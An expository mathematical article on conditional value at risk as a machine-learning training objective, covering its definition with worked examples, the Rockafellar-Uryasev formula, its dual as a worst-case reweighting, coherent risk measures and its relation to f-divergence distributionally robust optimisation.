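# Conditional Value at Risk as a Learning Objective and as a Limit of f-Divergence Robust Optimisation

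## What does it mean to train a model on its worst losses?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It was first used in finance to measure how severe an investment's worst losses are. When CVaR is used as the objective in machine learning, training minimises the model's average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, rather than over all examples as in ordinary training.

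### Loss, value at risk and CVaR

A loss ℓ is a number for how badly a model does on one example; larger is worse. For a model that predicts house prices it might be the squared gap between the prediction and the price. For a classifier, which gives a probability to each possible label, a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the model, x₁, …, xₙ for the training examples and P for the distribution they come from. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, solves

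minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ)].

Suppose a model has the following losses on ten examples:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 2.2, 5.0

Their mean is 1.0, which describes none of the ten losses very well. Eight are below it, and the other two account for 7.2 of the total of 10.

To isolate those two, one needs a threshold. The p-quantile of the loss is the smallest number t such that at least a share p of the losses are no larger than t. Value at risk (VaR) is the (1 − α)-quantile, or in other words the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

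VaR_α = min{t : P(ℓ > t) ≤ α}.

At α = 0.2 the VaR of the ten losses is 0.9, because exactly two of them are larger. CVaR is the average of those two, (2.2 + 5.0)/2 = 3.6. VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how far it extends. If the worst loss were 50 instead of 5, VaR would still be 0.9, while CVaR would rise to 26.1.

α is the tail fraction, the share of worst cases included in the average. Much of the finance literature states the level as 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" there is CVaR at α = 0.05. All levels below are tail fractions, even where the source uses 1 − α.

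CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail value at risk, mean excess loss, mean shortfall and superquantile. In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of risk measures, Royset (2022) accepts most of these names as synonyms today, but their original definitions were not all the same. They differed in how they treated a loss exactly at the threshold.

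### When the tail ends in the middle of an example

At α = 0.25 the tail of the ten losses should contain two and a half examples. The third-worst loss, 0.9, therefore counts half:

CVaR_0.25 = (5.0 + 2.2 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2.5 = 3.06.

Textbook descriptions of CVaR as "the mean loss above VaR" are wrong in this case, because CVaR at α = 0.25 is the average over the worst 25% of losses. VaR is still 0.9. The mean of the losses strictly above 0.9 is 3.6, which is the average over the worst 20%, and including the 0.9 in full gives 2.7, the average over the worst 30%.

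| Tail fraction α | VaR | Mean of losses above VaR | Mean of losses at or above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.60 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 5.00 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | none exist | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The trouble comes from atoms, single loss values that carry positive probability. In a finite dataset every loss is an atom. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, trace part of the confusion over names to this point: "tail-VaR" originally included the whole atom at the threshold and "mean shortfall" left it out, whereas CVaR splits it. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, gave a definition that does the splitting explicitly. In terms of losses it reads

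CVaR_α = (1/α) · ( E[ℓ · 1{ℓ > VaR_α}] + (α − P(ℓ > VaR_α)) · VaR_α ),

where E is the mean under P and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The first term collects the losses that lie wholly in the tail. The second tops the tail up to probability α with as much of the threshold loss as it takes. For the ten losses at α = 0.25 this is (0.72 + 0.05 × 0.9)/0.25 = 3.06 again. If the loss has a continuous distribution, the second term vanishes and CVaR is the mean above VaR after all.

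Acerbi and Tasche also proved that the same quantity is the average of VaR over all tail fractions between 0 and α, which explains the name "average value at risk". In the example, VaR is 5.0 for fractions below 0.1, 2.2 from 0.1 to 0.2, and 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.3. Its average from 0 to 0.25 is 3.06.

Splitting keeps CVaR continuous in α. As α goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the mean above VaR stays at 3.6 and then jumps to 2.7, while CVaR falls continuously between the same two values. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, regard the construction as a major innovation because it combines two discontinuous quantities, VaR and the mean above it, into a continuous one. The correction is tiny for a model with 50,000 training examples and distinct losses. It becomes large when many examples share one loss value, as they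 do when the loss only records right or wrong.

At α = 1 every example counts equally and CVaR is the mean loss, here 1.0. CVaR never decreases as α shrinks, and it approaches the largest possible loss as α falls towards 0. With n equally likely examples, it equals that maximum once α reaches 1/n, here 0.1. If the loss has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, CVaR grows without bound as α goes to 0.

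### Where CVaR came from

Banks and insurers need to know how much capital to hold against future losses, and by the late 1990s value at risk was a very popular way of working this out. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999; published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000) introduced the term conditional value at risk and a practical way to minimise it. Its formula turns the problem into an ordinary minimisation with one extra variable, a threshold. The tail fractions in common use were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The paper assumed continuous loss distributions. Its 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covered distributions with atoms, including those of losses from finite samples and scenarios.

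Part of the case against VaR was that it can penalise diversification. Royset's survey gives an example with two independent instruments, each of which yields one dollar per dollar committed with probability 0.9 and costs two dollars with probability 0.1. If an investor puts one million dollars into one instrument, VaR at α = 0.1 is −1 million, a gain, because the bad outcome has probability exactly 0.1 and so does not affect VaR. If the investor splits the money equally, the probability that at least one instrument fails is 0.19, and VaR rises to a loss of 0.5 million. Minimising VaR therefore favours putting everything into one instrument. CVaR at the same tail fraction is 2 million for the single instrument and 0.65 million for the split, so minimising CVaR favours the split.

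Sarykalin and colleagues point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that ignoring the extreme tail, as VaR does, is an advantage when the data or the model describe that tail badly. In such cases, CVaR can do worse on new data. This objection to CVaR also applies in machine learning, where an example can have an extreme loss simply because its label is wrong.

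### Why anyone would train this way

A model can have a low average loss and still perform very poorly on a small part of the data. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) cites speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents. These speakers make up a small share of the recordings, so better accuracy for them does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimises. In medical diagnosis or autonomous driving, the worry is more often about rare failures, since one bad error can do far more harm than many small improvements prevent. Developers also may not know the conditions in which people will use the model. If the mix of users or situations changes after training, examples that used to be rare can become common, and methods that adapt a model to a particular new population cannot help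 until that population is known. CVaR uses only the losses, so it requires no group labels and no data from the new population. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means that CVaR cannot distinguish a neglected group from a collection of unrelated hard cases.

Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) give a small example of the trade-off in *Superquantiles at Work*. They generated 80% of a dataset from one quadratic curve plus noise and the other 20% from a quite different one. They then fitted a single curve to all the points, first by ordinary least squares and then by minimising CVaR of the squared error at α = 0.1. The table gives the resulting absolute errors.

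| Absolute error | Least squares | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.23 | 10.62 |
| 80th percentile | 9.73 | 13.94 |
| 90th percentile | 17.29 | 15.93 |
| 95th percentile | 24.00 | 17.83 |

The 95th percentile falls by about a quarter, but the mean rises by almost half. The CVaR model is worse even at the 80th percentile, so the improvement is confined to the far end of the distribution. This toy problem was built so that no single curve can fit both groups. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much the mean would rise for a flexible model on real data. Laguel and colleagues also assume that outliers have already been removed, so that the remaining extreme points are worth fitting.

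### Reweighting and distributional robustness

There is another way to prepare for an unknown future, which is to name a set of distributions the model might meet and train for the worst of them. It starts from reweighting. A reweighting L gives each example a non-negative factor, with the factors averaging 1 under P. Multiplying the probability of each example by its factor produces a new distribution Q. Formally L is the density ratio dQ/dP, and the expected loss under Q is

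E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[L · ℓ].

For the ten losses:

- L = 1 on every example leaves the expected loss at 1.0.
- L = 2 on the two worst and 0.75 on the other eight gives (2 × 7.2 + 0.75 × 2.8)/10 = 1.65.

In the second line, the two hard examples are twice as common. The model is unchanged, but its expected loss is 65% higher.

An uncertainty set U is the set of distributions Q, or equivalently of reweightings, that one wants to guard against. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

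minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)],

where X is a random example. A set that contains only P gives back ERM. A larger set gives a more cautious objective, so everything depends on how one draws the boundary.

A standard way to draw it is to limit the distance from P by an f-divergence. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the factors:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

The uncertainty set is then U = {Q : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}, often described as a ball of radius ρ around P. With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, which gives the chi-square divergence, the reweighting by 2 and 0.75 has a divergence of 0.125 from P. A harsher reweighting, with a factor of 5 on the two worst examples and 0 on the rest, has a divergence of 2.0. With ρ = 0.125, the set includes the first reweighting but not the second.

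If the test distribution lies in U, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case value that training minimised. Duchi and Namkoong point out that this bound still holds for a shift milder than the worst one in the set, but that the robust model is not guaranteed to outperform the ERM model there. An f-divergence ball also cannot represent kinds of input that never occur under P, since reweighting can only make existing cases more or less common. Wasserstein balls, which measure distance by how far probability has to move, allow new cases, but Duchi and Namkoong note that they are much harder to compute with.

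The harsh reweighting above gives an expected loss of (5 × 7.2)/10 = 3.6, which equals CVaR at α = 0.2. The general claim is that CVaR at tail fraction α equals the largest expected loss over all reweightings with no factor above 1/α. Royset illustrates this with two decision makers. The first trusts the probabilities but dislikes large losses, and judges each option by its CVaR. The second cares only about expected loss but distrusts the probabilities, and judges each option by the largest expected loss an imaginary opponent can produce by multiplying each probability by a factor from 0 to 1/α, with the results still summing to 1. Both always give an option the same value. If the claim holds, training on the worst losses is the same problem as training for an unknown mix of the same kinds of cases.

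A further, less obvious claim is that CVaR is a limit of DRO problems over f-divergence balls. The chi-square divergence penalises large factors roughly by their square, and the ball limits the total penalty, but no single factor has a fixed upper bound. The Cressie-Read family of divergences replaces the square with a power k, and Duchi and Namkoong obtain CVaR as k goes to infinity, where the penalty becomes an upper bound on each factor. Whether that bound equals 1/α depends on how the radius ρ changes as k grows.

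## Why is CVaR both a minimum over thresholds and a maximum over reweightings?

Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding VaR and then averaging the losses beyond it. This is easy for a fixed model but awkward during training, because VaR and the set of worst examples can both change each time the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this problem by making the threshold another variable to minimise over. The reweighting form of CVaR then follows from linear programming duality, which pairs a linear minimisation problem with a maximisation problem that has the same optimal value.

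### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Write (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0. Then (ℓ − η)₊ is the excess of a loss over a threshold η, and it is zero for losses below the threshold. The formula is

CVaR_α = min over η of G(η), where G(η) = η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α.

G can be read as the total cost to a bank that sets aside a reserve η against a random loss, where each unit of reserve costs 1 and each unit of average shortfall costs 1/α. A larger reserve leaves a smaller shortfall, and the best reserve is the one at which the next unit would save exactly what it costs.

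The proof makes this precise by differentiating in η. Suppose η rises by a small amount δ. The first term of G grows by δ. The excess of every loss above η shrinks by δ, so the second term falls by δ · P(ℓ > η)/α. (Losses between η and η + δ lose less than δ, but their probability vanishes as δ goes to 0.) If η falls instead, losses exactly equal to η acquire an excess as well. The slopes on the two sides of η are therefore

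right: 1 − P(ℓ > η)/α  
left: 1 − P(ℓ ≥ η)/α,

and they differ only if there is an atom at η.

G is also convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. This is true of (ℓ − η)₊ for each single loss, and averaging preserves it. A convex function has its minimum wherever the left slope is at most 0 and the right slope at least 0, which here means

P(ℓ > η) ≤ α ≤ P(ℓ ≥ η).

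The thresholds with this property are the (1 − α)-quantiles of the loss, and the smallest of them is VaR. For α < 1 a minimum always exists, because the slope of G tends to 1 at very high thresholds and to 1 − 1/α, which is negative, at very low ones. Substituting η = VaR_α into G and collecting terms gives Acerbi and Tasche's definition of CVaR, including the term that counts only as much of the atom at VaR_α as is needed to bring the tail probability up to α.

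The argument with separate left and right slopes, which allows for atoms, comes from *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The paper also notes that no such formula exists for the mean of the losses above VaR, or for the mean of those at or above it. Sarykalin and colleagues report that Pflug defined CVaR as the minimum of G.

For the ten losses of the running example (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 2.2 and 5.0), G takes these values:

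| Threshold η | G(η) at α = 0.2 | G(η) at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 3.75 | 3.12 |
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 3.06 |
| 1.5 | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| 2.2 | 3.60 | 3.32 |
| 3.0 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At α = 0.2, a fifth of the losses lie above any threshold from 0.9 up to 2.2, so the slope there is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0 and every threshold in that interval gives the minimum of 3.6. At α = 0.25, the slope is −0.2 just below 0.9 and +0.2 just above it, so 0.9 is the only minimiser and the minimum is 3.06, as before.

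Any other threshold overstates CVaR. A threshold that is too high by δ overstates it by at most δ, because the slope of G never exceeds 1. A threshold that is too low by δ can overstate it by up to (1/α − 1) · δ, which is 19δ at α = 0.05.

### Training with the threshold as an extra variable

With the formula, the training problem becomes

minimise over θ and η: η + (1/(αn)) · [(ℓ(θ; x₁) − η)₊ + … + (ℓ(θ; xₙ) − η)₊].

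This joint minimisation over θ and η has the same minimum as minimising CVaR over θ alone. If (θ\*, η\*) is a solution, θ\* minimises CVaR and η\* is a (1 − α)-quantile of that model's losses. There is no need to sort the losses or estimate a quantile separately. η\* equals VaR unless the minimising thresholds form an interval, as at α = 0.2 above, in which case it may be higher.

The objective is again an average over examples. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an ERM problem in the model parameters and η, so the stochastic gradient methods used for ERM apply to it, although they run into difficulties when α is small.

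CVaR also preserves convexity. In linear regression with squared error, or in logistic regression, the loss on each example is a convex function of θ, so ℓ(θ; x) − η is jointly convex in θ and η. Its positive part is also jointly convex, because it is the larger of two convex functions, and so is the average over examples. Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a convex function of the other, so CVaR is convex in θ and any local minimum is a global one. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so this guarantee does not hold for such models, though the objective keeps its simple form.

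VaR can be non-convex even when every individual loss is convex. Suppose a model makes the same prediction θ for four equally likely outcomes, 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the loss is the absolute error. At α = 0.5, VaR is the second-smallest of the four errors and CVaR is the mean of the two largest.

| Prediction θ | VaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
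| 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

VaR has local minima at 0.5, 3 and 5.5. An optimiser that starts near 3 would stop there, where VaR is four times its lowest value. The predictions 0.5 and 5.5 have the lowest VaR, but each fits two outcomes closely and misses the other two by about 5. CVaR is constant at its minimum between 2.5 and 3.5 and rises on either side.

CVaR is an upper bound on VaR, so a portfolio with low CVaR must also have low VaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev present as an advantage of their method. But the bound can be loose. Here, the predictions that minimise CVaR have a VaR of 2 or more, although 0.5 is possible.

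*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* explains that CVaR is more stable than VaR because the minimum value of an optimisation problem generally responds to changes much more smoothly than the location of the minimum does. CVaR is the lowest value of G, and VaR is the place where G attains it. In the ten-loss example, lowering α from 0.20 to 0.19 moves VaR from 0.9 to 2.2 but raises CVaR only from 3.60 to 3.67.

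The formula can also be used to constrain CVaR. Since every threshold gives an upper bound on CVaR and the best threshold gives CVaR exactly, CVaR_α ≤ c holds if and only if some η satisfies G(η) ≤ c. A developer could minimise the average loss while keeping CVaR at α = 0.05 below a limit, or impose limits at several tail fractions with a separate threshold for each. The 2002 paper illustrates this with a portfolio that tracks a stock index, where limiting the CVaR of the tracking error could reduce risk on both the data used to build the portfolio and later data.

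If the losses are linear in θ, as the loss of a portfolio is in the amounts invested, the whole problem is a linear programme. To get rid of the positive parts, one introduces a new variable uᵢ for each example and solves

minimise over θ, η, u: η + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/(αn)  
subject to uᵢ ≥ ℓ(θ; xᵢ) − η and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

At the optimum, each uᵢ is as small as the constraints allow, so it equals the excess. The same method works for the absolute error of a linear model, which is the larger of two linear functions and so needs two constraints per example instead of one. Linear programming solvers are mature and find a global optimum, but the number of variables and constraints grows with the dataset.

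### From thresholds to weights

For a fixed model the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are just numbers, and the linear programme has only η and the uᵢ left as variables. Its dual is a search for the best lower bound on its value. Take the constraints in the form uᵢ + η ≥ ℓᵢ, multiply each by a non-negative number Lᵢ/n and add them up:

(1/n) · Σ Lᵢuᵢ + η · (1/n) · Σ Lᵢ ≥ (1/n) · Σ Lᵢℓᵢ.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the objective η + Σ uᵢ/(αn) provided that the left-hand side never exceeds that objective. Because η can have either sign, its coefficients must agree, so the Lᵢ must average exactly 1. Because the uᵢ are non-negative, it is enough that no Lᵢ exceeds 1/α. The best bound of this kind is the solution of

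maximise over L: (1/n) · [L₁ℓ₁ + … + Lₙℓₙ]  
subject to 0 ≤ Lᵢ ≤ 1/α for every i, and (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n = 1.

By the duality theorem, this maximum equals the minimum over η and u, which is CVaR. The Lᵢ therefore reweight the data. Levy and colleagues write the same problem with probabilities qᵢ = Lᵢ/n, each at most 1/(αn).

The equality also holds for distributions that are not finite, and one can check it without the theorem. For any reweighting L with values between 0 and 1/α, and any threshold η,

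E[Lℓ] = η + E[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α.

The equality on the left uses that L has mean 1, and the two inequalities use L ≥ 0 and L ≤ 1/α in turn. So no permitted reweighting gives an expected loss above G(η), whatever the threshold. To reach the minimum of G, let η be VaR and set L = 1/α on all losses above it and L = 0 on all losses below. Both inequalities then become equalities, since a loss exactly at the threshold contributes nothing to either. The losses at VaR receive whatever common weight brings the mean up to 1, namely

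(α − P(ℓ = above VaR)) / (α · P(ℓ = VaR)), with P(ℓ = above VaR) short for P(ℓ > VaR_α).

This weight lies between 0 and 1/α because P(ℓ > VaR) ≤ α ≤ P(ℓ ≥ VaR), the condition that made VaR a minimiser of G.

The solution is greedy. With n examples there is a total weight of n to hand out and a maximum of 1/α for each. The worst example gets the maximum, then the next worst, until the remaining weight no longer suffices for a full share. The example at the boundary takes what is left and all easier ones get zero. No other allocation does better, because moving weight from a harder example to an easier one can only lower the reweighted loss. For the ten losses this gives:

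| Loss | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum weight 1/α | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Reweighted mean loss | 1.82 | 3.06 | 3.60 | 5.00 |

At α = 0.25, the example with loss 0.9 gets half the maximum weight, just as it counted half when the tail contained two and a half examples. At α = 0.05, the maximum weight of 20 exceeds the total weight of 10, so the limit has no effect and the worst example gets all the weight.

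In this problem, the threshold η is also the rate at which the maximum reweighted loss changes with the average weight allowed. At α = 0.25 the two worst examples already have their maximum weight. If the weights could average slightly more than 1, the extra weight would go to the example with loss 0.9, and the reweighted loss would rise by 0.9 per unit of extra average weight. At α = 0.2 extra weight would again go to the example with loss 0.9, but a reduction would come off the example with loss 2.2. Any η from 0.9 to 2.2 is consistent with the same allocation, which is why G was flat over that range.

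Raising the maximum weight, 1/α, makes the objective more pessimistic, but equal increases add less and less. For a fixed η, G is a straight line in 1/α. CVaR is the lowest of these lines at each point, so it is a concave function of 1/α. For the ten losses, raising the maximum weight from 1 to 2 adds 0.82 to CVaR, from 4 to 5 adds 0.54 and from 5 to 6 adds 0.28. Raising it beyond 10 adds nothing. The 2002 paper uses this concavity to prove that CVaR is continuous in α.

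All of this assumes a fixed model. During training the losses change, so the ranking of the examples and the worst-case weights change too. Minimising CVaR is therefore different from picking hard examples once and fitting a model to them.

### The worst subpopulation

A factor of at most 1/α on every example may seem an arbitrary restriction. It has an exact interpretation in terms of subpopulations, which Duchi and Namkoong state with a reference to the literature and which takes only a few lines to prove. A distribution Q satisfies L = dQ/dP ≤ 1/α if and only if

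P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′

for some other distribution Q′ and some β between α and 1. In words, Q describes a part of the population P that makes up a share of at least α.

Suppose first that P splits in this way. Then P(A) ≥ βQ(A) for any set A of cases, because Q′ cannot contribute a negative amount. So Q(A) ≤ P(A)/β ≤ P(A)/α, and no case is more than 1/α times as common under Q as under P.

Now suppose instead that L ≤ 1/α. If α = 1, the factors average 1 and never exceed 1, so they all equal 1 and Q is P itself. If α < 1, take β = α and construct the remainder Q′ with the density ratio

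L′ = (1 − αL)/(1 − α).

This is non-negative because αL ≤ 1, and its mean is (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1, so Q′ is a probability distribution. Since αL + (1 − α)L′ = 1, mixing Q and Q′ in proportions α and 1 − α gives P.

CVaR_α is therefore the largest mean loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the whole. The subpopulation with the largest mean loss can always be chosen to have share exactly α, because enlarging it would only add cases with equal or lower loss.

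Membership of a subpopulation in this sense can be probabilistic. If each case x joins with probability αL(x), the overall probability of joining is α, and the cases that join have distribution Q. For the ten losses at α = 0.25, the two worst examples always join, the example with loss 0.9 joins half the time and the others never join. Partial membership of this kind arises naturally in a population. If a speech recogniser stores only the recording and its transcript, several speakers may correspond to the same kind of recording, and only some of them belong to a given group. The group's reweighting is L(x) = P(group | x)/P(group), which cannot exceed 1/P(group). So for every group with a share of at least α, CVaR_α bounds the group's average loss from above, even though training never uses the group labels.

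The bound can be far from tight. In the example, a group made up of the cases with losses 5.0 and 0.1 would have a mean loss of 2.55, while the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3.6. Here x includes both the input and the correct answer, so group membership may depend on both. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this makes the approach more conservative than most methods for adapting to a new population, which let the mix of inputs change but keep the relation between input and answer fixed.

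In a stylised example they show what happens when α becomes very small. The data come from several groups, each with its own centre and the same normal noise, and the task is to find the single point with the smallest squared error. At α = 1 the best point is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α goes to 0, the best point for CVaR moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group centres. With nine-tenths of the population centred at 0 and one-tenth at 10, the best point moves from 1 to 5. This point minimises the worst-group error, even though the method has no information about group membership. The result concerns the full distribution rather than a finite sample, where very few examples would carry any weight when α is small.

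### CVaR as an f-divergence problem

To obtain the set of reweightings with no factor above 1/α as an f-divergence ball, choose

f(t) = 0 if 0 ≤ t ≤ 1/α, and f(t) = ∞ otherwise.

This choice of f is valid because a function that is zero on an interval and infinite outside it is convex, and f(1) = 0 since α ≤ 1. The divergence of Q from P is then zero if L stays within the limit with probability 1, and infinite otherwise. So DRO over the ball of radius ρ around P is equivalent to minimising CVaR_α for every finite ρ ≥ 0. Duchi and Namkoong set ρ to 1.

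The radius ρ has no effect here because α controls the size of the set instead. Ordinary f-divergence problems fix f and enlarge the set by raising ρ, whereas with the step function the set is enlarged by lowering α, which changes f itself. Imposing the divergence as a constraint is equivalent to subtracting it from the expected loss as a penalty, because the penalty is always zero or infinite. Levy and colleagues use the penalty version in their general framework.

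Under the chi-square divergence, the harsh reweighting of the ten examples by 5 and 0 is much further from P than the mild one by 2 and 0.75. Under the step function at α = 0.2, both have divergence 0. Raising one example's factor to 5.01, with the rest adjusted to keep the mean at 1, makes the step function's divergence infinite, even though the chi-square divergence is below 1 if the other nine share the remaining weight equally. The step function does not penalise factors up to 1/α, so the worst-case reweighting uses the full factor of 1/α wherever possible. Smooth functions f penalise each further increase in a factor more heavily, and their worst-case weights rise gradually with the loss.

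### Coherence

The agreement between a tail average and a worst case over distributions is an instance of a general theorem on risk measures, which are rules that assign a single number R(Z) to a random loss Z. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a reasonable measure should have and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of losses they are:

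- Monotonicity: if Z is never larger than Z′, then R(Z) ≤ R(Z′).
- Translation: adding a constant c to every loss adds c to R.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by λ > 0 multiplies R by λ.
- Subadditivity: R(Z + Z′) ≤ R(Z) + R(Z′).

Under technical conditions, a measure has these properties exactly when it is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. In lecture slides, Wang (2016) credits this theorem to Artzner and colleagues for finitely many outcomes and to Delbaen (2000) for general probability spaces.

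Any worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions is coherent, because expected loss under a single Q satisfies the four conditions and taking the maximum over Q preserves them. The maximum preserves subadditivity because the distribution that is worst for Z + Z′ need not be the worst for Z or Z′ separately, so the maximum of the sum cannot exceed the sum of the maxima.

Conversely, for n possible outcomes with losses z₁, …, zₙ, subadditivity and positive homogeneity make R a convex function of the losses. A convex, positively homogeneous function is the maximum of all the linear functions q₁z₁ + … + qₙzₙ that never exceed it. The coefficients qᵢ are non-negative by monotonicity and add up to 1 by the translation property, so they are probabilities, and R is the largest of the corresponding expected losses.

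For CVaR, the set contains the distributions whose reweighting factors are at most 1/α. VaR has no such set because it isn't subadditive, as the diversification example with two instruments shows. The mean of the losses strictly above VaR has no such set either when the loss distribution has atoms, and this would cause trouble in training. If the 0.9 among the ten losses is changed to 2.2, the three largest are 5.0, 2.2 and 2.2. At α = 0.25, VaR is 2.2 and the mean above it is 5.0. If one of the two losses of 2.2 then rises to 2.3, VaR stays at 2.2 but the mean above it drops to 3.65. The score improves by more than a quarter even though the model got worse on one example and better on none. CVaR rises from 3.32 to 3.36.

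Artzner and colleagues already knew of such problems with discrete losses and suggested a coherent replacement, the "worst conditional expectation", which is the worst average loss over whole events with probability above α. At α = 0.25 such an event must contain at least three of the ten original losses, so the result is 2.70 instead of 3.06. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* describes this measure as impractical because one can compute it only in very narrow circumstances. Splitting the atom makes CVaR coherent and keeps its formula easy to minimise.

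Some familiar ways to penalise risk are not coherent either. Sarykalin and colleagues mention the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which violates monotonicity. If two equally likely outcomes both have a loss of 10, the mean plus twice the standard deviation is 10. If one of the losses falls to 0, the mean falls to 5 but the standard deviation rises to 5, so the score rises to 15.

Monotonicity also limits when CVaR can change the choice of model. Suppose one model's loss is no more likely than any other model's to exceed t, for every threshold t. Its VaR is then lowest at every tail fraction, and so is its CVaR, which is an average of VaRs. ERM and CVaR agree on such a model for all α. Duchi and Namkoong show that this occurs in linear regression if the true relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Given the full distribution, both methods recover the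 true coefficients, although with limited data the robust estimate may be less precise than ordinary least squares. CVaR can lead to a different model only when lower losses on some cases come with higher losses on others.

Like CVaR, the DRO objective over any f-divergence ball is coherent, because it is a worst case over distributions. Duchi and Namkoong also cite a representation theorem due to Kusuoka, which shows that each of these objectives is the largest value obtainable by averaging CVaR over different tail fractions, with the mix of fractions chosen from a set that depends on f and ρ. They add that it is hard to work out precisely which subpopulation sizes correspond to a given divergence ball.

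## How does a limit on f-divergence produce a tail objective?

CVaR comes from a step function that gives each reweighting either no penalty or an infinite one, whereas a smooth f penalises every departure from P. Under a smooth f, the worst-case weights rise with the loss at a rate that depends on f.

### The general dual

For a fixed model, finding the worst case over a ball of radius ρ means solving

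maximise over L ≥ 0: E[Lℓ]  
subject to E[f(L)] ≤ ρ and E[L] = 1.

Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit on divergence, and a multiplier η of either sign to the condition that the factors average 1. This gives the Lagrangian

E[Lℓ] + λ(ρ − E[f(L)]) + η(1 − E[L]) = λρ + η + E[L(ℓ − η) − λf(L)].

For any permitted L the λ term is non-negative and the η term is zero, so the Lagrangian is at least E[Lℓ]. Its maximum over all L ≥ 0, with the two constraints dropped, is therefore an upper bound on the worst case. Without the constraints, one can choose the factor t for each case separately. For a case with loss ℓ, the best choice yields

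max over t ≥ 0 of [t(ℓ − η) − λf(t)] = λf\*((ℓ − η)/λ),

where f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0, the convex conjugate of f. Every pair (λ, η) gives a bound of this kind, and the lowest bound equals the worst case:

worst-case loss = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of E[λf\*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η.

There is no duality gap, because the original problem maximises a linear function over a convex set and L = 1 strictly satisfies the divergence constraint. At λ = 0, the first term is defined as its limit as λ decreases to 0. If f is finite everywhere, this limit is zero when no loss exceeds η and infinite otherwise, so at λ = 0 the formula gives the largest possible loss.

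Duchi and Namkoong credit this dual to two papers. *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013) showed that robust versions of linear optimisation problems stay tractable for most commonly used divergences. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2017) treated such worst cases as coherent risk measures on general probability spaces.

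The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR is a special case of the dual. For the step function, f\*(s) is the largest value of st for t between 0 and 1/α, which is (s)₊/α. The first term of the dual then becomes E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α for every λ. Since λ now appears only in the term λρ, the best λ is 0, which leaves the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.

For a smooth f, λ is the price of divergence: a small increase in ρ raises the worst-case loss by λ times that increase. The dual also shows what the worst-case weights look like. At the best t, the gain from a little more weight, ℓ − η, equals its cost, λf′(t), so

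L = (f′)⁻¹((ℓ − η)/λ),

or L = 0 if even the first bit of weight costs more than it gains. Convexity of f makes f′ increasing, so harder examples never get less weight than easier ones. With the usual normalisation f′(1) = 0, η is the loss at which an example keeps a weight of exactly 1.

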